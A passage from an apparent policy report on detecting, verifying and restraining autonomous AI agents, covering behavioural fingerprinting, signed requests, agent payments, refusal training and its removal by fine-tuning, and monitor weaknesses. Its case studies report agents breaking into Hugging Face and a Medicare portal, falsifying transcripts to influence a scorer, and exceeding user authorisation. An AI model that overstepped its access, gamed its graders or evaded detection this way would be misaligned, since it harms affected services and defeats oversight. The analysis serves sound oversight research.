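It also needed a fairly long visit. The average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, such as clicks or key presses, 0.56 after 50, and 0.72 after 100.

These results depend heavily on the classifier having been trained on the same scaffold and website it is tested on. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and a second scaffold. A classifier trained on one scaffold and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing (0.17). Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier trained on one website and tested on the other scored below 0.30, even with all 14 models in the training data.

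The classifier was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most models. But it did worse than chance on three of the four task sets for the model that was easiest to identify when included in training.

Changes in an agent's behaviour have a similar effect. In one test with four models, a change in behaviour reduced the classifier's F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining on examples of the new behaviour raised it to 0.96. Kang and colleagues expect imitating a person closely to be costly, but did not test this. Some agents offer stealth modes, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these often made an agent easier to detect.

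As with Rahman and Tajdari's power classifier, the remedy is to retrain on new examples. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier takes about three seconds to train, and collecting the main data took about three days and $2,890 in fees for hosted models. A verifier could repeat this for every popular product at each new release. But it can't collect examples from a private agent it doesn't know about, and someone who writes a scaffold for a forbidden purpose has no reason to supply them.

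Better identification also has drawbacks for people who comply. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result as a security risk, because a hostile site that knows which model is visiting can choose an attack known to work on it. To catch agents by their typing, a site also has to record how all its human visitors type.

### Agents that declare themselves

A declared agent identifies itself to the sites it visits, so they don't have to infer from typing patterns that it is an agent. Older methods of identification are weak. An agent can put a name in its headers, but anyone can copy that name. Its provider can publish a list of IP addresses, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers.

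A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. The current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
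2. For every request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key. It adds the time of signing and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours later.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks that it matches the signature.

The check fails if anyone alters the signed parts of a request. Someone who intercepts the request may still be able to reuse its signature on the same site until the signature expires, unless the agent signs more of the request.

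Each provider makes its own keys instead of getting them from a central authority, and the draft does nothing to stop a provider from abandoning one address and starting again at another. A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

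A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a file in which the provider states its identity and keys, the agent's purpose, and how many requests to expect. A site could compare the expected number of requests with its own log, but it would have to take the stated purpose on trust.

Web Bot Auth is still a work in progress. The working group's version replaced an individual draft by Meunier and Major in August 2026, and the current text expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it. Some products already use signatures. Of the six agents Fayolle and colleagues studied, ChatGPT Agent is the only one they report as identifying itself with a signature.

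Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned visitor may be a person, an ordinary script or an agent whose provider chose not to sign. Providers may see little benefit in signing. In the same tests, ChatGPT Agent got stuck at one of Cloudflare's checks, while OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed it without identifying themselves as agents. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT Agent's headers caused the problem, but they don't say that its signature was to blame.

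A law could require agents to sign their requests. An inspector could then direct each commercial product to a test page and check whether its requests were signed. This test would take little effort and be reliable for the published version, but it would miss privately built agents. Sites would still need fingerprinting to find those.

A detector's flags become less reliable as more providers comply with a rule that agents sign their requests, because there are fewer unsigned agents to catch but just as many people to flag by mistake. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents, and its detector detects 95% of unsigned agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits. If half the agent visits are signed, the detector flags 9,500 agent visits and 9,800 human visits, so 49% of its flags are correct. If 90% are signed, it flags 1,900 agent visits and the same 9,800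 human visits, so only 16% are correct.

### How much traffic comes from agents

These studies take their figures for bot traffic mainly from companies that sell protection against bots and so have an interest in making the problem look large. Fayolle and colleagues report that Cloudflare and the security company Thales attribute between 30 and 50% of web traffic to bots of all kinds. Wang and colleagues cite another Cloudflare estimate, that AI bots made 8.7% of web page requests in 2025.

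Wang and colleagues describe a third Cloudflare figure, 38.7%, inconsistently. In one place it is the share of the million most popular websites that AI bots visited in 2024, and in another it is the share of all web traffic that came from those bots. The first reading is far more plausible, because AI bots made 8.7% of page requests a year later.

None of these percentages measures autonomous agents. "AI bots" include crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes and programs that fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. A vendor also cannot count bots it doesn't recognise. Cloudflare's detection missed six of the seven agents in the FP-Agent study, so a count based on it could include many agents in the human total.

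A verifier could make its own estimate by running a detector on a sample of sites and correcting for the detector's errors. If the detector flags a share s of visits, the true share of agents is

p = (s − f) / (d − f)

where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Say the detector flags 3% of visits and has a detection rate of 95%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, agents make up about 2.1% of visits. With a rate of 2.7%, the limit calculated above for the FP-Agent study, they make up about 0.3%. The estimate changes sevenfold within a range that the study can't rule out, so a useful survey would first need a much larger test on ordinary visitors.

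### Supervision and work outside the web

Even a site that recognises an agent perfectly can't see whether a person is supervising it. Claude for Chrome works in the user's own browser, and the user may be watching or asleep. In Kang and colleagues' study, 7 of ChatGPT's 30 sessions took about 700 seconds, much longer than the others. The researchers suggest the agent may have been waiting for confirmation or reasoning for longer, but the trace doesn't show which. A hosting provider has the same difficulty when it finds a five-minute gap in its log.

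Web Bot Auth allows an agent to sign extra information, so a provider could add a statement that a person had approved an order. The signature would show who made the statement, but not whether it was true. It could still be useful evidence later, since a provider would have trouble denying that it had signed a false statement.

Websites cannot observe much of what agents do. The invoice agent visits no websites, and the bookshop's agent may compare wholesalers' prices without visiting their sites if its search tool uses an API. A request to an API involves no screen, mouse or keyboard, so behavioural fingerprinting has no data to analyse. The API's owner may know which account made the request, and services that process payments or detect intrusions have their own evidence. A coding agent that works overnight inside a company's private network may leave no trace outside it.

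An agent may also spread a task over many sites, so that each site has a record of only part of it. If an agent compares prices at 20 wholesalers and makes ten clicks at each, Lugoloobi and colleagues' results suggest that each site would have little chance of identifying the model. Signatures could show that all 20 visits came from the same provider's agents. But a provider can use one address for all its customers, and then only the provider's records would connect the visits to the bookshop.

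## Recognising agents through payments, accounts and affected services

A wholesaler that ships 20 books to a bookshop needs an address and a payment, whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. An agent that works for a long time often needs money, and may also need online accounts, rented servers or a phone number. The companies that supply these keep records for their own reasons, such as preventing fraud, and the agent's owner can't edit them. Organisations that an agent harms also have records, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much a verifier could learn from them.

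### Buying books by card

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help online shops distinguish approved shopping agents from unwanted bots. It uses signed web requests, as Web Bot Auth does, but Visa vets the agents and publishes their keys. Mastercard has a similar scheme called Agent Pay. A purchase by the bookshop's agent might go like this:

1. The owner registers a card with the company that provides the agent. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number reserved for that agent, and the owner sets a spending limit.
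2. The agent opens the wholesaler's site and signs its requests. The signed part includes the time and whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.
3. The wholesaler checks the signature against the key that Visa has published.
4. The agent pays with the token. The network matches it to the real card, and the owner's bank approves the payment.

The token is good evidence that software made the purchase, but it doesn't show whether the owner read the order first. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closer to recording that. A shopper who is present signs the finished basket, while an absent one signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The payment message indicates which was signed. A bank could then have a record of the approval setting, which is otherwise hidden in the scaffold, although a person can still sign a basket without reading it.

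### Buying data with a stablecoin

Card fees make very small purchases impractical. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 in 2025 for these small payments. Agents can make them in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

Suppose the bookshop's agent wants to buy a list of wholesale prices for one cent. It requests the list, and the seller's server returns web status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet software signs a payment and resends the request with the payment attached. The server usually passes the payment to a company called a facilitator, which checks it and submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger of transfers. The agent then gets the list. The seller doesn't need to open an account for the buyer or ask for a name.

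| Purchase | Party | What it records | Does this identify the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books by card | Wholesaler | Order, delivery address, agent's signature | Usually |
| | Card network | Token, agent, seller, amount | Through the bank |
| | Bank | Cardholder, seller, amount | Yes |
| | Agent's provider | Instruction, spending limit, any approval | Usually |
| Data by stablecoin | Seller | Request, IP address, paying address | No |
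| | Facilitator | Both payment addresses, amount, time | No |
| | Public ledger | Both payment addresses, amount, time | No |
| | Exchange that sold the stablecoin | Customer's identity, address that received the coins | Yes |

A verifier needs no permission to search a cryptocurrency's public ledger for addresses that make small payments all night. But an ordinary script can pay in the same way, and one agent can use several addresses. To find out who controls an address, an investigator would have to trace the coins back to an exchange that had checked its customer's identity, then persuade or compel the exchange to cooperate.

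### What identity checks reveal

Regulated cryptocurrency exchanges in most large economies have to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Cloud hosts generally don't, and many accept a customer with a working card and an email address, so their best evidence of the customer's identity is often the evidence held by the bank that issued the card.

An agent has no legal identity and can't open a bank account in its own name, so every account leads to a person or firm that a verifier can question. But although the bank checks who opens the account, it doesn't check whether a person or an agent operates it afterwards.

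Most agents don't need a special payment scheme. A bookshop's owner could save the shop's card in a browser and let an agent use it to order from a wholesaler. The wholesaler would receive the usual name, card number and delivery address, and the bank would process a payment from the bookshop to its regular supplier. Banks look for fraud by comparing a payment with the customer's past spending, so the payments of an agent that does its job well look like its owner's. If the bank asks for a code from the owner's phone, a person has probably approved that payment, but the bank learns nothing about the agent's other steps.

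Lawmakers could require agents to pay only with tokens issued for agents. An inspector could test commercial products for compliance but would miss a private agent that used its owner's card. A rule on signed web requests has the same limitation.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Services that want to keep automated accounts out could ask for proof of personhood. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government or another trusted issuer give each person at most one digital credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each website would know the holder by a different pseudonym, so two websites couldn't combine their records. The company World issues a credential based on a scan of the eye. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting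 scans there in 2024, which suggests that a compulsory version might face considerable resistance.

A credential shows that a person stands behind an account, not that the person is using it. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for agents that act for them. Credentials are useful mainly for limiting how many accounts one person can open. If a service allows one account per credential, anyone who wants 1,000 accounts for agents needs the credentials of 1,000 people. That would hamper someone running many fake customers but not the bookshop, which needs one account. The separate pseudonyms that make the proposal acceptable to users would also make it less useful for enforcement, because they would prevent a verifier from following one agent across several services.

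### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a host of AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) let readers reconstruct who noticed what.

| Date | Who | What they noticed | From which records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI | Agents in a test were probing its internal network | Alert from a security monitoring tool |
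| July 5 | OpenAI | Someone had taken control of an internal software service | Alert after the service failed |
| July 13–16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had broken in | Security records, sorted by a language model |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Unusual activity linked to the same kind of test | Alert from the monitoring tool |
| July 20 | Both | They were investigating the same attack | Matching credentials and account details |

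The main break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, after using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It concluded that agents had run the whole attack, but it could not identify the model. It considered whether the agents used a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, they belonged to a developer that was testing its own models with reduced safeguards.

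OpenAI had far better records but didn't connect them with the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. After the June 27 alert, for instance, staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

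OpenAI's staff discovered the connection three days later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. It isn't clear whether they had recognised the name as OpenAI's before the two companies shared their findings.

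OpenAI (2026) reported in its first public statement on the attack and later updates that the agents used four accounts on four outside services, with credentials that the account holders had left exposed. An investigator who asked the services for the account holders' names would have got the names of four people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents also used publicly available web tools, so there may have been no payment to trace. The stored files were still valuable evidence because of their contents.

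Outside investigators later added details that Hugging Face could not have got from its own logs, including the agents' likely motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The transcripts suggested that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions.

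Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, mistakenly believing that the scorer would read them. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, though they call these agents often unreliable, and they didn't examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. The account of July 19 and 20 therefore depends largely on OpenAI, though Hugging Face's separate evidence supports the attribution.

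### The Medicare portal

The affected service fared much worse in Australia's case. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, dates this to between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, which was still June 18 in the United States.

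Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, 54 days after it happened, when the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI told the agency 29 days later, in a September 10 email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability.

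Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

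OpenAI's account also changed. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In both versions, OpenAI had found no access to patients' records. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency with no records of its own would have had trouble correcting the first version.

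Even complete records may not be enough to determine whether an agent did anything wrong. OpenAI's agents also retrieved survey statistics from a health agency in the state of Victoria, and the company said it was unclear how much of this data should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies.

Most operators could not afford the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was searching around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Asking the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has informed whether they had noticed anything beforehand would give a rough real-world detection rate, which would be more useful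 than two famous cases.

### How many agents such evidence would catch

A verifier can find a forbidden agent through the harm it does only if the agent harms an outsider, the victim notices, and someone traces the activity to its source. The detection rate is the share of forbidden agents that harm an outsider, multiplied by the share of those cases that victims notice and the share of noticed cases that investigators trace. If these shares are 2%, 50% and 50%, the detection rate is 0.5%, or 50 agents out of 10,000.

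Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, but attribution depended on OpenAI's records. Services Australia never noticed. Better monitoring of websites would raise n, and cooperation between victims and operators would raise a, but neither would change h.

Reports from operators can reveal incidents that the victims missed. Australia is considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Such a duty might have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI sent its email, but not the 54 days before it had documented the breach. It would also do little when someone runs an open-weight model at home and doesn't know what the agent has done or prefers not to report it.

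A low detection rate matters less if the rule exists to prevent serious harm, because the agents that cause harm are the most likely to leave evidence. Payment records can also help identify agents that trade, at least when they use a scheme that identifies them as agents. For a ban on autonomous operation itself, both kinds of evidence come too late and miss too many agents. The invoice agent sends its reminders from the firm's own email account, buys nothing and harms nobody, so no bank or victim would have reason to report it.

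## Training models to refuse autonomous operation

Even the invoice agent needs its model for every step, so a developer could train the model to refuse autonomous work. Because the refusal would be trained into the weights, it would be present wherever someone runs them, including on an office computer that no verifier can inspect.

Developers already train models to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons. Requests to operate autonomously are harder to refuse because they are usually harmless in themselves and break the rule only when the operation hasn't been approved.

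### Behaviours that a rule could require

Developers and auditors need the same definite behaviour to train and test. For example, the model might have to stop after a set number of steps, ask for approval before certain actions or decline to start other agents. In each case, it must decide when to do so from its input text alone.

| Behaviour | What the model can go by | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
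| Stop after ten steps without approval | The number of tool results since the last message from a user | That the text covers the whole task |
| Ask before making a payment | The name and description of the payment tool | That a person gave the answer |
| Decline to start other agents | A tool or command that starts one | That it isn't already one of several agents on the same job |

A model that counts tool results would restart its count near zero whenever the scaffold summarised the history, even if the scaffold was not designed to deceive the model.

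### Ways to produce the refusal

The simplest method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Each example would pair a prohibited request with a response that stops or asks for approval. In a pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned several small open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20 to 62 percentage points. But two others stopped using tools for harmless requests as well, and another began to repeat fragments of tool calls. The pilot included only one training run per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

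In reinforcement learning, a grader would give a full score if the model stopped at the limit and asked for approval, and zero if it carried on. Some tasks would have to include a valid approval, or the model could get full scores by always stopping. A ban on long-horizon reinforcement learning would therefore need an exception for training models to stop.

The company that hosts a model can add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and responses and blocks those that breach the rule. The classifier could also use the company's records, such as those showing that an account starts a session at 2 a.m. every day. But the classifier runs on the company's servers, so it can't block anything if someone downloads the model's weights and runs them elsewhere.

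Two other methods are meant to keep working after the weights are public. Developers can leave examples of agentic work out of the training data, or train the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily undo the refusal.

### The same request in a chat and in a loop

Suppose a rule forbids agents to place orders without a person's approval. One afternoon, a bookshop owner pastes three wholesalers' prices into a chat product and types "Order 20 copies from the cheapest." The model outputs an order, and the product waits for the owner to approve it. That night, the shop's scaffold uses a template to send the model the same prices and the same sentence. The model outputs the same order, but the scaffold places it immediately. Only the second order breaches the rule, because no person approved it.

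A model refuses prohibited and harmless requests at the same rate when their text is identical, because its output depends only on that text and on random choices unrelated to the rule. If it refuses 90% of such requests, it blocks 90% of the prohibited ones and 90% of the harmless ones.

In practice, some prohibited requests contain a clue, such as a scheduler's note that nobody is present. If the model refuses every request with a clue, its detection rate is

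d = c + (1 − c)f

where c is the share of prohibited requests that contain a clue and f is the rate at which the model refuses requests without one. If c is 30% and f is 5%, the model catches 33.5% of violations. Whoever writes the scaffold decides what the text contains, so c is likely to be lowest among the people a verifier most wants to stop.

The model also receives approvals as text. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) argues that a model can't authenticate a person from a conversation, and that applications should never treat its judgement as proof of permission. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested models that monitor agents' actions. When the text no longer mentioned that an authorisation was unverified, one model's approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60%, and another's from 9% to 98%. Telling the monitors to reject unverified authorisations did not reliably fix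 this, because some still approved risky actions and others rejected legitimate requests.

A cryptographically signed approval would be much better evidence. But software outside the model would have to check the signature, and that software would then be enforcing the rule.

### Refusals in conversation and in tool use

The closest evidence on refusal concerns harmful requests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models refused 110 malicious agent tasks, which require tools, and similar chat requests, which need only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 50% of the agent tasks and 73% of the chat requests. Three Claude models refused 82 to 89% of the agent tasks and 89 to 96% of the chat requests. Developers have since replaced all these models, but researchers still found a gap in 2026.

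Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version with tools. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required authorisation. The researchers then calculated

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

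This measure leaves out requests that the model would have accepted in chat anyway.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low divergence is less reassuring than it looks. The model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. The safety reminder in the last column was part of the model's standing instructions. The scaffold's author writes those instructions and can leave the reminder out.

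The versions with tools referred to specific tools by name, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The scaffold also had no memory or planning, so the test covered single decisions more than long tasks. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the model and requests the same and found a larger drop in refusals, from 58% in a chat format to 3% in an agent format.

A model can also refuse a request in writing and still carry it out. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, 34% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn.

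A model can refuse less often without causing more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of harmful requests when used alone but only 8.7% as part of the scientific agent DrugAgent. Yet harmful requests rarely succeeded in either setting (2.7% alone and 1.3% in DrugAgent). But an agent that fails at its task without refusing has still run unsupervised, which a ban on autonomy forbids.

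Studies of when agents stop are more relevant to such a ban. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should finish the task. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, means it should refuse or ask. A model has to get both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses would score zero.

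The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have finished but held back in only 59% of the tasks they should not have finished. Some failures came from ignoring available information. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, that reason had already appeared in a tool result. Newer models may do better, but progress has been uneven. Correct stops became more common across generations of Claude and Gemini models and less common in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families.

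*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed what a user has authorised, for instance by deleting emails when asked only to suggest deletions. Across 286 tasks, each run with 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and scaffold, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference to this rate.

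The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. Asking may have kept them within bounds, or caution may have led them both to ask and to stay within bounds. The simulated user in this experiment always answered and never approved a forbidden action, and people writing a rule can't assume that real users will do the same.

Asking a person to approve an action also has no effect if the scaffold carries it out regardless of the answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows on the automation platform n8n that carried out a protected action after a person had rejected it.

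### The cost to legitimate automation

Opponents can object that built-in refusal would block work that nobody wants to prohibit. A programmer who leaves an agent running tests overnight might find that it stopped at step ten to wait for approval. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. A model that wrongly stops at 1% of permitted steps would interrupt 39% of tasks with 50 such steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

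Strengthening refusal can also suppress harmless tool use. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. Amplifying it further nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the output.

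Repeated steps can also help enforce the rule, because each one gives the model another chance to stop. If a model has an independent 59% chance of stopping at each step past the limit, only about 1% of runs will continue for another five steps (0.41⁵). In practice, however, the text the model reads changes little from one step to the next, so a model that fails to stop once will probably fail again.

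Supporters could propose exemptions for firms with a legitimate need. The model can't confirm from text that a customer is exempt, so the provider would have to check the account and switch the refusal off. That is feasible for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to release an exempt version to selected firms, and a single leak would make that version available to everyone.

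### How well refusals survive modification

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. To measure how far safeguards can be removed, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing help. A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

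All 21 models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, could be modified to score above 0.74. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.86 or more. A hardening method called TAR lowered one model's worst score by 0.12. But even before any modification, the hardened model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original.

Some hardening did help against a much weaker modification. Hossain and colleagues tuned a method called Booster, which then reduced one model's score after such a modification from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help prevent accidental loss of refusal, since even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. But it gives little protection against someone who is trying to remove the refusal.

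Published claims of durability need outside testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers found that the defences resisted only several hundred. Fine-tuning a small model for several hundred steps is a modest job on a single server, far smaller than the training runs that most verification proposals aim to detect.

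All these results concern harmful requests. A refusal to work autonomously might be even more fragile, because a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own agent tasks would be training it directly against the refusal, perhaps without realising it.

### Models built without agency

Filtering the training data may be harder to undo than training a model to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 experiment, apparently *Deep Ignorance*, that removed text about biological hazards before training. Filtering made the model over ten times more resistant to learning this material through later fine-tuning than methods applied after training did. Anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model, which takes more work than removing a refusal.

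A developer could similarly leave records of tool use and long tasks out of the training data, and skip reinforcement learning on agent work. Bengio and colleagues' proposed "Scientist AI" has a related aim.

The analogy with biology is weak, though. Hazardous biology is a fairly separate topic, whereas ordinary instructions, emails and computer programs contain examples of how to choose a next step. Removing all such text would leave a poor model. A scaffold can also carry out the steps that a purely predictive model describes. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work from 2022 that prompted a model to combine reasoning with actions, before developers routinely trained models as agents.

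Filtering would therefore probably make agents less capable without preventing developers from building them. The lost ability could still matter for work that takes days, because a developer would need a lot of training to restore it. It would matter much less for the invoice agent's eight steps.

### How an auditor would certify a refusal

An auditor would start with paired test tasks, as in *AgentAbstain*, but with a valid approval in one version and none in the other. The scoring has to cover what the agent does as well as what it says. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) has suitable criteria for approvals, which classify a run as unsafe if the agent treats silence, delay or a pending request as consent.

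The auditor also has to distinguish refusal from inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't count a response as a refusal if the model only says it lacks the necessary tool. Such a model might well continue if given the tool. To stop developers from training on the test, the auditor could keep some tasks secret, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with 30% of theirs, or generate new ones for each audit.

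Even if a model stopped correctly in all of 263 independent tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.1% (at 95% confidence). A service that handles a million such tasks a day could then have up to 11,000 failures a day. The result would also apply only to the scaffolds tested. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of runs in which agents exceeded their authorisation varied from 10.5 to 26.6% across their 24 combinations, so the auditor should test each model with several scaffolds.

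For an open-weight model, the auditor would then modify the weights and repeat the test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends full access to the weights for such audits, and calls worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning necessary before release. A certificate could state how often the model failed to refuse after a given amount of modification, for example "under 1% failures after 1,000 training steps".

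Few developers have published results of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known case of a frontier open-weight model with reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release. The *TamperBench* results suggest that current models would fail a demanding version of the test.

Finally, the auditor would record a hash of the certified weights, so that a verifier could match them to the deployed model by replaying some of its outputs. Any change to the weights, including compression to fit smaller hardware, would require a new test. This could work for a hosted model, because the provider controls every copy in use. For an open-weight model, the certificate describes the file the developer released, and a verifier cannot match it to a modified copy on a private computer.

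### Treaty-Following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states keep their promises to each other by using AI agents built to refuse actions that would breach designated treaties. The agents would otherwise follow their government's instructions. They would still be autonomous, but a treaty could forbid actions such as attacking critical infrastructure or conducting AI research at an uncontrollable speed. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work.

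The main attraction is less intrusive monitoring. A state may reject inspections of everything its agents do because such inspections would expose secrets. If it could prove that its agents were built to refuse prohibited actions, its rivals might not need to see what the agents do. The article also argues that states should be legally responsible for what these agents do, and considers special tribunals to settle how an agent should interpret a treaty.

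However, the state would also control the weights and could fine-tune the refusal away. Its rivals would have to confirm which model each agent was running, including agents in military and intelligence services. Much of the intrusion would remain, though inspectors would be checking software instead of conduct. The agents would also have the same problem as the bookshop's model. Whether an action breaches a treaty can depend on facts that the text they are given leaves out or misstates, such as whether a computer network belongs to a hospital.

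The article's claims are conditional on solving the technical, legal and political problems. One of its examples, agents that apply export controls in international trade, looks more feasible than military use, because trading partners would have their own records of what the agents approved.

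## Who could carry out the checks and with what access

Verifiers' access depends on who they are, which limits what they can check. An auditor can't certify a model's refusals without its weights, and a verifier can't use a power meter without permission to install it.

| Verifier | Evidence it could obtain | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state under a treaty | Satellite images and intelligence; declarations, site visits and monitoring devices if the treaty provides for them | That its intelligence services haven't missed a hidden site; what the other side's military does with its agents |
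| International inspectorate | Declared sites, chip records and staff interviews, within the treaty's limits; tips from member states | That the declarations are complete and the tips honest |
| Domestic regulator | Company documents, models and staff; providers' logs and bank records where the law allows | What its own government runs in secret; what people run on their own computers |
| Evaluator inside a company | Training runs, records of internal agents, conversations with staff | That the company shows it everything relevant; what customers do with the model |

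A rival state has the strongest motive to inspect thoroughly, but it is also the inspector an operator has most reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues expect operators to trust a third party more, because it has less interest in stealing their secrets. But a third party takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. One compromise would be a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

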